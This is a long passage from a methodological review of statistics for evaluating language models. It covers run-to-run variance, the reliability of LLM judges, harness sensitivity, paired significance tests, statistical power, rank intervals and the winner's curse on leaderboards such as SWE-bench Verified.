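Zhou and colleagues estimated both terms on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming, and used the site's own judge to check whether each program worked. For the median model, *μ_w* was about a third of *σ_b*². The table applies that ratio to a model that scores 80%.

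| Items | Runs per item | Answers generated | 95% interval (points either way) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 3.5 |
| 500 | 5 | 2,500 | 3.1 |
| 500 | unlimited | – | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 2.5 |
| 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 | 1.6 |

Doubling the number of items narrows the interval more than rerunning the same items any number of times. In the LeetCode data, unlimited reruns would have narrowed the interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the model that benefited most.

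Pooling the results of repeated runs in the simple formula gives an interval of the wrong width. Five runs on 99 problems produce 495 results. Zhou and colleagues found that using *n* = 495 makes the interval about half as wide as it should be for estimating how the model would do on new problems, which NIST calls generalized accuracy. For estimating accuracy on these 99 problems alone, which NIST calls benchmark accuracy, the interval is about twice as wide as it should be, because the formula treats differences in difficulty between the problems as noise.

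Extra runs do make sense when items are expensive. If *c_p* is the cost of one more checked problem and *c_g* the cost of one more generated answer, the number of runs that gives the most precision for the money is

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{\mu_w\,c_p}{\sigma_b^2\,c_g}}$$

With Zhou and colleagues' figures, five runs are the best choice when a new problem costs about 88 times as much as one answer. Problems that experts write by hand can easily cost that much. An evaluator needs at least two runs to estimate *μ_w*, and Zhou and colleagues suggest a pilot with two or three.

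The estimates come from one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are, and 0.3 is fairly low. Many of the problems were also either easy or far too hard for a given model. Repetition would be more useful at a higher temperature or with more problems of medium difficulty.

### When another model does the grading

Open-ended answers have no reference to match, so evaluators often ask a language model to grade them, and its grades can vary too. Tran and colleagues compared this variation with the variation in the answers themselves, using six of their web applications and three models. They had each model build every application five times and graded each result once. They also graded one finished version of each application five times. The standard error was 3.5 to 5.0 points for the rebuilt applications and 1.0 to 3.0 for the regraded ones.

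Gemini 3.1 Pro's rebuilt applications scored 19.4% on average, while the fixed ones scored 37.6%, apparently because that set had turned out well. Grading the fixed set five times gave a standard error of 1.0 point, but reporting only that interval would have hidden that the score was almost twice the model's average.

Ayyagari found that a judge can change its verdict between runs even when its version is fixed and its temperature is zero, contrary to a common belief. The test used Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts on which a judge, here Gemini 2.5 Pro, compares each model's answer with an older model's answer. Ayyagari ran the comparisons ten times for each of ten models. The verdict changed at least once on 12.5% of the comparisons, and on those, any two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. The likely causes are rounding differences and the way cloud services process requests in batches,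 though Ayyagari did not test them.

These changes mostly cancel out in the total. With a disagreement rate of 4.9%, a model's win rate has a standard deviation of at most 0.7 points between runs, whereas the random choice of 500 prompts contributes a standard deviation of about 2.2 points for a model that wins half its comparisons. The top one, top three and top five models were the same in all ten runs. Among other judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed with itself on 0.13% of the Arena-Hard comparisons and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on about 5%. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, Sonnet 4.5 disagreed with itself on 9.7%. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the top three on Arena-Hard differed in about half of the pairs of runs.

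Replacing the judge changes scores more than rerunning it does. On MT-Bench, where a judge marks answers out of ten, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average mark of 9.58 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 7.64 to the same answers. On Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only one of four judges to rank itself above Qwen3-235B. That looks like self-preference, but Ayyagari had cut off some long answers, and the judges may have differed in how they marked those.

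Tran and colleagues checked their model judges against people, who marked each of the 1,401 steps in 18 applications as a pass or a fail. The human reviewers agreed with each other on 89 to 94% of the steps. Three of the model judges agreed with the humans on about 85%, but the fourth, GPT-5.2, agreed on 36%, below the roughly 50% expected from tossing a coin. This comparison exposed a consistently wrong judge, which rerunning the judges would not have done.

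### Changing the prompt or the scoring method

The harness is the code and settings used to score a model on a set of items. It includes the prompt, the order of the answer options and the method for extracting the model's answer.

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, varied only the prompt. They tested six embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for search and classification and accept a short instruction describing the task. With the help of language models, they wrote about 40 reasonable instructions for each of 11 datasets. The model bge-small ranked last with the default instructions, but first when it had its best instructions and every rival had its worst. Each of the other five models could also be ranked first this way. This could not happen on a public leaderboard, since each developer controls only their own prompts. In a more realistic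 test, where one model used its best instructions and the others kept the defaults, bge-large rose from fifth to third. Most published scores were above the median for the model's prompts, perhaps because developers publish the wording that worked best. All six models are small, so larger ones may be less sensitive to the prompt.

Some large changes in score come from mistakes. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. One benchmark limited answers to five tokens, but the service that ran GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16. Every request failed, the scoring program found a few matching letters in the error messages, and the model got 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it got 81.4%. Another benchmark left unreadable answers out of the total. Gemma-4 gave two readable answers to 1,000 questions,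 got both right and scored 100%. Errors like these can be corrected, so counting them as natural variation would exaggerate the uncertainty of a careful evaluation.

The choice between two common scoring methods is harder. An evaluator can let the model write an answer and have a program extract the chosen option. Or the evaluator can skip the writing and pick the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, which is called likelihood or log-probability scoring. Both are standard. On RedSage-Bench, a set of security questions, they rank two models in opposite orders:

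| Model | Written answer | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 45.7% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 85.9% | 59.2% |

Reversals this large are unusual. Eight of the ten models scored differently under the two methods, but the median gap was 2.8 points.

### The fragility grid

Parupudi's study from August 2026 varies the harness more systematically. In it, 12 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters each answered 3,679 four-option questions from ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA under 26 settings. For 24 of the settings, the study combined four prompt formats with six orders of the options and had the models write their answers. The other two used likelihood scoring, in which the prompt leaves out the list of options and the program compares the probability of each option's full text as a continuation of the question. Parupudi calls this design a fragility grid and chose only settings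 that an evaluator could defend.

Four models took first place under at least one setting:

| Settings | Winner | Winner's accuracy | Lead, in questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain letters (6) | gemma4-31b | 87–89% | 158–206 |
| Letters in parentheses (6) | gemma4-31b | 81–82% | 187–240 |
| Digits instead of letters (6) | qwen3-14b | 60–63% | 91–292 |
| Longer instruction (6) | gemma4-31b four times, qwen3-14b twice | 74–75% | 7–27 |
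| Likelihood scoring (2) | llama3.3-70b once, mixtral-8x7b once | 61% | 1 and 3 |

Two of the four winners had clear leads. The other two won by one question and three questions, and without TruthfulQA the number of winners falls to three. The change in mixtral-8x7b's position is still large, from 11th of 12 under the reference setting (plain letters in the original order) to roughly level with the leader under likelihood scoring. Gemma4-31b's scores ranged from 31% to 89%. Its lowest score probably also comes from likelihood scoring, where it ranked ninth and tenth.

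The results from the digit settings are somewhat suspect. The best score with digits was 63%, and it seems unlikely that every model lost that much knowledge when "A" became "1". The program allowed eight tokens for an answer and marked it wrong if it couldn't find a digit from 1 to 4. The results don't separate wrong answers from ones the program couldn't read, so part of the range may come from the kind of fault that Berriche and colleagues would fix.

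Parupudi's boldest claim is that the items on which models are stable don't support the leaderboard's ordering of neighbouring models. An item is stable for a model if the model gets it right under all 26 settings or wrong under all 26. On the items that were stable for both models in a pair, five of the 11 neighbouring pairs had identical results. Four more pairs differed on a single item out of 75 to 158. In the last two pairs, each model got some items right that the other got wrong, and these differences cancelled out.

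The definition makes a tie almost inevitable. Suppose the stronger model knows an answer and gets it right 26 times, while the weaker model guesses. If its guesses were independent, the weaker model would be wrong all 26 times with a probability of 0.75 to the power of 26, or about 0.06%. It would almost always guess right at least once, so the item would count as unstable and drop out, even though it shows the difference between the two models. The remaining items are mostly ones that both models know or that both consistently get wrong. Real models don't guess independently, and an item would stay in if the weaker model chose the same wrong option every time, but the filter removes most of the evidence before the comparison starts.

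Keeping only the questions that are stable for both models also removes most of the items, leaving between 72 and 336 of the 3,679 questions, depending on the pair. A model can't have more stable right answers than it has right answers in its worst setting, and gemma4-31b has stable right answers on only about 4% of the questions. Parupudi acknowledges that the samples are small and doesn't claim that the models are equal.

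A simpler measure from the same study is the number of settings under which the lower-ranked model comes out ahead:

| Higher-ranked model | Lower-ranked model | Lead under the reference setting (points) | Items stable for both | Settings that reverse the order (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma4-31b | llama3.3-70b | 4.8 | 75 | 8 |
| gemma4-12b | qwen3-14b | 0.1 | 158 | 21 |
| qwen3-32b | qwen3-4b | 5.2 | 72 | 1 |
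| qwen3-4b | gemma4-e4b | 4.8 | 143 | 12 |
| llama3.1-8b | mixtral-8x7b | 1.3 | 336 | 19 |
| mixtral-8x7b | llama3.2-3b | 8.2 | 230 | 0 |

The bottom row contradicts the claim about ties. No setting put llama3.2-3b ahead of mixtral-8x7b, so the harness can't have produced their order, yet the two models tie on the stable items, as every other pair does. The order of qwen3-32b and qwen3-4b is nearly as consistent across settings.

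Other rows support a more modest version of Parupudi's argument. One lead of 4.8 points reversed under 8 settings, and another of that size reversed under 12. Such a lead looks safe by the usual standard, because with 3,679 questions, chance variation in the questions moves a score near 88% by about one point either way. Adding more questions of the same kind would not have revealed these reversals.

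On both the security questions and the grid, changing only the scoring method can reverse the order of two models, but the method that favours Gemma differs. On RedSage-Bench, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma-4 did far better with log-probabilities than with written answers. In the grid, the model of the same name and size led with written answers and fell to ninth or tenth under likelihood scoring. The difference probably depends on the details of each method rather than its name. The grid's likelihood method hides the options from the model, and a written-answer score depends on how the program extracts the choice. On RedSage-Bench, changing the matching rule from exact to prefix raised another model, Primus-Merged, from 0.3% to 80.0% on the same text.

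Neither study shows how much the strongest current models' scores would vary. Parupudi could not run those models under controlled settings and so left them out of the grid. The grid's eight-token limit also prevented the models that were tested from reasoning before they answered. For a product that reads written answers, scoring written answers is the natural choice, provided the evaluator counts the unreadable ones separately and reads a sample of them.

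## Comparing and ranking systems

Suppose system A gets 80% of 1,000 items right and system B gets 78%. The 95% intervals are 77.5% to 82.5% for A and 75.4% to 80.6% for B. The test may still be able to separate the two systems even though these intervals overlap, because both systems answered the same items. Each interval allows for the chance that the test's makers drew unusually easy or hard items, but an easy draw would have raised both scores and left the gap about the same.

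### The items on which two systems differ

A better comparison goes item by item. Here is one way the 1,000 answers could fall:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 740 | 60 |
| A wrong | 40 | 160 |

On 900 items the systems do equally well or equally badly, so the 2-point gap comes entirely from the other 100, of which 60 favour A and 40 favour B. McNemar's test, which Gorman and Bedrick ran on their taggers, uses only those 100. If the systems were equally good, each of these items would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The test computes how often 100 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 60 to 40, in either direction:

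$$p = 2\sum_{k=60}^{100}\binom{100}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{100} \approx 0.057$$

By convention, a difference is significant if *p* is below 0.05, so this one is not quite significant. A common shortcut is to divide the squared difference of the two counts by their sum, which gives 20² / 100 = 4, and look up the result in a table of the chi-squared distribution. This gives *p* = 0.046, which is just below the threshold.

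The same thing happens on real leaderboards. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reports that gemma-7B led Llama-3-8B by 0.46 points on the 10,042 items of HellaSwag, with *p* = 0.049 by the shortcut and 0.054 by the exact test. Both results are weak evidence of a small lead, so the difference between the two methods is not a good reason to choose either model.

The paired calculation also gives an interval for the gap itself. In the example, the gap is 2.0 points, plus or minus 2.0. If A and B had answered different sets of 1,000 items, the margin would be 3.6 points, and matching the paired precision would take more than three times as many items. Across 40 comparisons of open models, Kotawala found that the formula for separate sets required a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired formula.

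*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends testing the differences between two models question by question instead of comparing their summary scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) notes that a single error bar beside each model on a leaderboard can't in general be used for every comparison, because the margin for a pair depends on how often those two models disagree. The same paper finds that the randomness in the models' own answers usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of items does. Pairing cancels the difficulty that both models face but not each model's own randomness, so repeated runs can help a good deal here, even though they do little for the precision of a single score.

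### The paired bootstrap

McNemar's test needs answers that are simply right or wrong. For F1 scores or marks out of ten, evaluators can use the paired bootstrap, which treats the test set as a stand-in for the population it came from:

1. Draw as many items as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that some items appear twice and others not at all. Keep both systems' scores on each item together.
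2. Compute A's average minus B's average on this draw.
3. Repeat thousands of times and sort the differences.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. If zero lies outside the range that remains, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

Kotawala checked the methods on simulated data with 500 items. When the two systems were equally good, every method wrongly reported a difference about 5% of the time, as intended. When the systems differed by an amount that should be detected 80% of the time, the bootstrap and the McNemar shortcut typically detected it 79% of the time and the exact test 76%. The exact test is a little cautious, which is reasonable when a wrong claim would have serious consequences.

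Some metrics have no score per item. BLEU, a standard measure of machine translation, compares word sequences across the whole test set at once. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2018) recommends a randomization test for such metrics. A program swaps the two systems' outputs on a random subset of sentences, recomputes the gap between their scores, and repeats this thousands of times. If few of the shuffled gaps are as large as the original, the original gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

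### How many items a comparison needs

With a *p* of 0.057, the 1,000 items may simply have been too few to show that A is better. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For a paired comparison, the number of items that achieves this is

$$N^* = \left(\frac{2.80\,\sigma_D}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where *δ* is the gap and *σ_D* is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences. The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% threshold, and 0.84, for the 80% power. With right-or-wrong scoring, *σ_D* is close to the square root of the share of items on which the systems disagree. In the example that share is 10%, so *σ_D* is 0.316 and a 2-point gap needs about 1,950 items. With only 1,000, the test would miss a real 2-point lead about half the time.

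A small lead can be easier to establish than a larger one, because the number of test items needed depends on how often the two models disagree as well as on the gap between their scores. In Kotawala's analysis of the ten best open models on MMLU-Pro, the first model led the second by 1.2 points, and about 1,700 items would have been enough to detect that lead because the two models got nearly the same questions right. The fifth led the sixth by 1.9 points, but those two disagreed far more often, so detecting the lead would have taken about 5,800 items.

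Common power calculators assume that the two systems answer separate items. Multiplying their result by one minus the correlation between the systems is meant to correct for this, but it gives about half the right number of items for three of the five formulas and tools that Kotawala tried. For example, with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, it gives 515 items instead of 1,028.

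Before 2020, few NLP papers considered statistical power. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, estimated it by simulation. The simulation starts with an assumed gap and rate of agreement between two systems, generates thousands of artificial test results, and runs McNemar's test on each. The share of significant results is the estimated power. They used this method to find the smallest improvement over the best system of May 2020 that each benchmark could detect with 80% power, then compared it with the average improvement in papers that claimed a new record. All gaps are in points of accuracy.

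| Benchmark | Items | Smallest detectable gap | Average reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI (pronouns) | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 8,862 | 0.56 | 2.23 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On the three small benchmarks, the typical claimed improvement was well below what the test could reliably detect. Card and colleagues suggest enlarging such test sets or retiring them. Their figures are approximate because they depend on a fitted estimate of how much a new system would agree with the old one, but for WNLI the smallest reliably detectable improvement was about three times the typical claimed one.

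Low power also exaggerates the leads that reach significance. If A's true lead is 1 point and the systems again disagree on 100 of 1,000 items, the exact test requires a split of at least 61 to 39, which is a lead of 2.2 points. Every significant result in A's favour would therefore show a lead more than twice the true one, and a journal or leaderboard that publishes only significant gains will accumulate exaggerated ones.

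### Many comparisons at once

Ten systems make 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about two false differences on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 45 tests would need a *p* below 0.0011. Holm's method is less strict. It compares the smallest *p* with that same threshold, the next smallest with 0.05/44, the one after with 0.05/43, and so on, stopping at the first test that fails.

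Both corrections cost power. For 40 comparisons, Bonferroni roughly doubles the number of items needed to detect a given gap. Kotawala compared five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four tasks, ten pairs per task, and counted the pairs for which the benchmark had too few items to give 80% power, before any correction:

| Gap (points) | Pairs | Too few items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 3 | 3 |
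| 1 to 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 to 5 | 10 | 4 |
| More than 5 | 23 | 0 |

The total of 11 rises to 14 with the correction. This standard is stricter than significance because it requires a gap of 2.8 standard errors instead of 1.96. The problem is still common by the ordinary standard. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such tests, re-analyses a public comparison of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking are not significant after correction.

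### From pairwise tests to a range of ranks

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, turn pairwise tests into a rank interval, the range of leaderboard positions that a model could plausibly hold. For each model, they count the rivals that are significantly better and the rivals that are significantly worse. With *M* models in total,

$$\text{best rank} = 1 + \#\{\text{better}\}, \qquad \text{worst rank} = M - \#\{\text{worse}\}$$

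If a model in a group of 15 is significantly worse than three rivals and significantly better than eight, it could rank anywhere from 4th to 7th. Each comparison uses a paired t-test, which divides the average difference between two models by its standard error. Holm's method corrects for the number of rivals.

This version guarantees 95% coverage for each model separately. A reader who picks the model with the best interval on the leaderboard needs a stronger guarantee, because that choice favours intervals that erred in the model's favour. For this purpose, Neuhof and Benjamini correct across all 210 directed comparisons among the 15 models together, which makes every interval at least as wide as before but keeps them all valid at once.

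Like Szymański and Gorman's analysis of the taggers, their method can ignore differences too small to matter by testing whether one model beats another by more than a margin, such as two points of accuracy. The evaluator should set the margin before seeing the scores.

### What counts as one observation

A paired test needs a list of differences, and a large benchmark offers several ways to make one. Neuhof and Benjamini used published MMLU results for 15 models, each tested on 57 subjects with 100 wordings of the prompt. They sampled 100 questions per subject, giving 570,000 answers per model, and built rank intervals in three ways.

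| One observation is | Number | Rank intervals |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 570,000 | Clearly separated |
| The average for one prompt | 100 | Much the same |
| The average for one subject | 57 | Overlapping; three models could be fourth |

The average gap between any two models is identical in all three analyses. Only the estimate of its uncertainty changes.

Suppose model A beats model B by 10 points in 30 subjects and loses by 10 points in the other 27, for an average lead of half a point. If the models disagree on 30% of the 570,000 answers, the standard error calculated from answers is 0.07 points, about a seventh of the lead. The standard error calculated from subjects is 1.3 points, more than twice the lead. Both calculations are arithmetically correct. A did better on this exact collection of answers, but there is almost no reason to expect it to do better on a 58th subject.

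The first calculation also counts each question 100 times, once per prompt, much like pooling repeated runs. Neuhof and Benjamini warn that it supports conclusions only about the evaluation set. Having fewer subjects than prompts doesn't explain the overlap, since the ranking stayed just as clear when Neuhof and Benjamini cut the prompts to a random 57.

With a two-point margin, however, the intervals overlapped whichever unit they used, so part of the clear ranking in the first analysis came from differences that most users would never notice.

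Whether subjects are the right unit depends on the claim. A claim that a model has better general knowledge extends to subjects outside the test, so the relevant uncertainty comes from variation between subjects. A hospital that cares only about MMLU's clinical questions can ignore the other subjects and treat each clinical question as one observation. Neuhof and Benjamini could still distinguish several groups of models in clinical knowledge, but in virology all 15 were nearly equivalent. Subject-level analysis also makes the convenient assumption that MMLU's 57 subjects were drawn at random from a larger population, although the benchmark's makers chose them deliberately.

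Kotawala found a similar effect on MMLU-Pro after accounting for the tendency of questions from one subject to favour the same model. Among the nine neighbouring pairs in the top ten, the number that the benchmark had too few questions to separate rose from four to six. The most striking case was the fourth model's 6.6-point lead over the fifth. Detecting it would take 432 questions if they were independent, but 13,621 when they are grouped by subject, because the lead came mostly from particular subjects. The benchmark has only 12,032. The estimate is rough because MMLU-Pro has only 14 subject categories, and other sensible groupings left between five and nine pairs unresolved.

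A model's average rank can vary much less than its rank on one new subject. To estimate a range for that rank, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, build a rank interval for each subject, sort the lower ends and the upper ends, and cut off a chosen share of the extreme values. The remaining range should contain the model's rank on a new subject drawn from the same population. These ranges are wide. The paper's example, with 44 models and 51 tabular datasets, uses settings that guarantee only 45% coverage.

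### The winner's curse

Choosing the system with the highest score selects for luck as well as ability, so the top score tends to overstate how good that system is. This effect is called the winner's curse. Unlike adaptive overfitting, it doesn't require anyone to have tuned on the test set, so it also affects benchmarks whose test sets are hidden.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, simulate two models that solve 50.0% and 50.5% of tasks in the long run. When each is tested on 500 tasks, the worse model comes first 43% of the time. The winning score averages 51.5%, which overstates the winner's true ability, which averages 50.3%. When one model is ten points better, it nearly always wins and the overstatement almost disappears.

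To estimate the overstatement on a real leaderboard, they start from a table with a row for each task and a column for each model:

1. Draw a random sample of tasks with replacement, smaller than the full set. For 500 tasks they draw 268. Each draw takes a whole row, so results on the same task stay together.
2. Score and rank all the models on this sample.
3. For each position in the new ranking, subtract the model's score on the full set from its score on the sample. The model in first place will usually have done better on the sample.
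4. Repeat 5,000 times and average the excess for each position.
5. Shrink the average by the square root of 268/500, because a smaller sample involves more luck, and subtract the result from the published score at that position.

The smaller sample is meant to handle near-ties. If two models are equally good, any gap between their published scores is due to chance, but a bootstrap with the full 500 tasks would largely preserve that gap as if it were real. With fewer tasks, the noise is larger relative to the gap, so the two models swap ranks more often.

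The same samples show how often each model takes each rank. Xu and colleagues report the range containing the middle 80% of a model's ranks, then group models into tiers. Starting from the top, they add a model to the current tier if its range shares at least one rank with the range of every model already in it.

They applied this method to a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries and 500 tasks. Each task is a real software problem from GitHub, and a system solves it if its code change passes the project's tests. Two entries tied for the lead at 79.2%, and the method lowered both scores to 78.3%. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the samples, and the third-placed entry came first in 26.4%. Both leaders' rank ranges ran from 1st to 6th, and the leading tier had 13 members. With ranges that kept 99% of the positions, the tier grew to 29.

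A correction of 0.9 points is large for that leaderboard. Its top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The largest was for the instruction-following part of LiveBench, which had only 50 tasks in the data. There, 19 of 81 models shared the leading tier. Benchmark makers can reduce the overstatement by adding tasks, but halving it takes about four times as many.

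### Checking the correction

Nobody knows a real model's true ability, so Xu and colleagues tested the correction by randomly splitting each benchmark's tasks in half. They ranked the models on one half, then scored them on the other, which had not been used to choose the leader. With 200 splits per benchmark, the leader's scores on the two halves differed by an average of 2.38 points across the 14 benchmarks before the correction and 0.73 after it. On SWE-bench Verified, the difference fell from 1.96 points to 0.18. These errors are larger than those on the full benchmarks because chance affects scores more when there are half as many tasks.

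The correction worked less well elsewhere in the ranking. For second place on SWE-bench Verified, the uncorrected score was 0.66 points too high and the corrected score was 0.72 points too low. The correction can also lower a clear winner's score too much. In the simulation with a ten-point gap, it subtracted 0.18 points from a score that was overstated by less than 0.01.

The proof assumes that models fall into tiers whose members are exactly equal, with clear gaps between the tiers. Real models are seldom exactly equal, and the method is least certain when their differences are about the size of the noise. The proof also assumes independent tasks, but SWE-bench Verified draws its 500 tasks from only 12 software projects. The assumption made little difference on that benchmark, where the correction for first place was 1.12 points with independent tasks and 1.16 points with resampling of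 whole projects, both before averaging over the two tied leaders.

The position ranges need more caution than the score correction. In simulations by Neuhof and Benjamini, bootstrap rank intervals covered the true ranks of tied models 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals from pairwise tests. Neuhof and Benjamini did not test the bootstrap version with smaller samples, which is meant for ties. Its 80% ranges describe how often positions occurred in the samples and don't guarantee 80% coverage of the true ranks.

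### Whether SWE-bench can order its leaders

In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked a simpler question about the same leaderboard, using a July 2026 snapshot with 134 entries on Verified. They ran the exact McNemar test on neighbouring entries among the top thirty of each public split (a subset of tasks), or among all entries if the split had fewer than thirty.

| Split | Tasks | Entries | Range of scores tested (points) | Neighbouring pairs | Significantly different |
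|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 500 | 134 | 8.8 | 29 | 0 |
| Lite | 299 | 84 | 21.1 | 29 | 0 |
| Multimodal | 301 | 12 | 18.3 | 11 | 0 |
| Test | 2,294 | 24 | 52.4 | 23 | 14 |

The results on the Test split show that the method can detect differences where they exist. Test has more tasks than Verified, and its entries score from 0.2% to 52.6%, so neighbouring entries on the leaderboard are typically 42 tasks apart. On Verified, neighbouring entries are typically one task apart, and their results differ on 61 tasks. With that many differing results, one entry would need to lead by about 16 tasks for the difference to be significant.

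The two leaders on Verified each solved 396 tasks. Both solved 378, neither solved 86, and each solved 18 that the other did not. McNemar's test therefore compares 18 with 18. The top ten entries all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so any differences among them come from the other 164.

Dropping the tasks that the top systems all solve or all fail makes the leaderboard look more decisive, but it doesn't make the ranking more conclusive. Liu and colleagues rescored the top thirty systems on only the 209 tasks that at least one of the top twenty had solved and at least one had failed. The spread of scores grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but there were still no significant differences between neighbouring systems, because a paired test already ignores tasks on which two systems do equally well.

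Adding more tasks of the same kind would be a slow way to separate leading systems. A typical pair near the top of Verified disagrees on 54 of the 500 tasks, and those disagreements split almost evenly. At that rate, the benchmark would need about 26,000 tasks to show a significant difference between the two. If the disagreements split 60 to 40, it would need about 900. Benchmark makers therefore gain more by adding tasks that some leading systems consistently solve and others consistently fail than by just adding more tasks.

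Liu and colleagues also group entries into tiers, starting a new one whenever an entry is significantly worse than the current tier's leader. The top thirty form three tiers of 8, 12 and 10 without a correction for multiple tests, and two tiers of 19 and 11 with Holm's correction. Xu and colleagues put 13 entries in their leading tier, so the size of that tier depends on the rule. Both studies find that the order of the first few entries is unresolved, but they don't confirm each other independently because they use largely the same published results.

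Entries that share a tier can still differ, because a test may not separate A from B or B from C but may separate A from C. Both studies also use only one published run per entry, and variation between runs would make the order even less certain.

Even a significant lead on SWE-bench would not show which language model is better, because each entry combines a model with a scaffold, the program that gives it tools and controls its steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears with nine scaffolds, and its scores differ by up to 29.8 points, more than three times the spread of the top thirty. Some of that difference reflects the teams' skill and effort, since nobody assigned scaffolds to models at random. Fewer than half of the entries on SWE-bench Verified name a single model in a usable form. Liu and colleagues advise organisations choosing a model to test it in the scaffold they will use.

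## Combining results into one number and publishing the parts

An organisation that tests models in its own scaffold usually runs several tests but has to choose one model. The easiest way to turn several scores into one is to average them. Every average gives each score a weight, even if nobody chose the weights.

A question-answering test might mix familiar questions, which have a close match in the training data, with new ones. System A might score 90 on the familiar questions and 20 on the new ones, while System B scores 80 and 30.

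| Share of familiar questions | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62 | 60 |
| 50% | 55 | 55 |
| 30% | 41 | 45 |

If *w* is the share of familiar questions, A's lead over B is 10*w* − 10(1 − *w*), or 20*w* − 10, so A leads only when more than half the questions are familiar. Benchmark makers seldom choose this share. In Natural Questions, a random split produced a test set in which 32.5% of the questions repeat a training question, and with that share B would lead by 3.5 points.

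Weights can reverse the order of two systems only if each system leads on some part of the test. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard questions, is half reasoning and half knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score 78% on the reasoning half, while on the knowledge half Opus scores 58% and Astra 50%. With equal weights, Opus scores 68% overall and Astra 64%. Opus's lead would range from zero on reasoning alone to 8 points on knowledge alone, so no weighting would put Astra ahead. Readers can check this from the subset scores without knowing which weighting is right.

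### Items, tasks and ranks

Averaging over items gives larger tasks more weight. If one task has 900 items and another has 100, the larger task gets 90% of the weight. Averaging over tasks gives each task half the weight, so an item in the small task counts nine times as much as one in the large task. Averaging over items suits a user whose own work has the same proportions as the test. Averaging over tasks makes more sense if the sizes only reflect how easily the test's makers could collect questions.

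Both methods are sensitive to one extreme score. A Borda count avoids this by averaging ranks instead of scores. On each task, a system gets one point for every system it beats and half a point for every tie. The next table applies both methods to the SuperGLUE scores that Declerck and colleagues list for the five leading systems and the human baseline. SuperGLUE has eight main tasks and two diagnostic sets.

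| System | Average, 8 tasks | Average, all 10 | Borda, 8 tasks | Borda, all 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vega v2 | 92.9 | 84.3 | 23.5 | 28.5 |
| ST-MoE-32B | 92.6 | 90.9 | 26 | 32 |
| Turing NLR v5 | 92.4 | 90.1 | 20 | 22 |
| ERNIE 3.0 | 92.2 | 89.9 | 17 | 19 |
| PaLM 540B | 92.0 | 90.4 | 15.5 | 21.5 |
| Human baseline | 91.5 | 90.8 | 18 | 27 |

Vega v2 has the best average on the eight main tasks but the worst average on all ten, because it scored −0.4 on one diagnostic set where the other four models scored between 67.8 and 72.9. A score that low may only mean that the team submitted placeholder answers. A Borda count puts Vega second on both the eight tasks and all ten, because it uses only the order of the systems on each task. But if Vega really can't do the diagnostic task, a user would want to know, and a Borda count treats finishing last by 68 points the same as finishing last by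 0.1.

A Borda count also depends on which other systems are in the table. Vega and ST-MoE each beat the other on four of the eight main tasks, so they would tie if they were the only two systems counted. ST-MoE leads in the table because of where the other systems rank. On one reading task, ST-MoE scores only 1.4 points higher than Vega, but three other models score between them, so it gains four Borda points on Vega.

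*Vote'n'Rank* (2022) applied several voting rules to SuperGLUE and its predecessor, GLUE. The Borda count largely agreed with the average on the top four places in GLUE and the top six in SuperGLUE, but the human baseline could take a leading position under some of the rules. Declerck and colleagues found that the human baseline ranked 23rd on GLUE and eighth on SuperGLUE by the usual average. *What are the best systems?* (2022) recommends another rank-based method, the Kemeny consensus, which chooses the ranking that disagrees with the individual task rankings on the fewest pairs of systems. In the paper's experiments, this method was more robust than the average and led to different conclusions about which systems were best.

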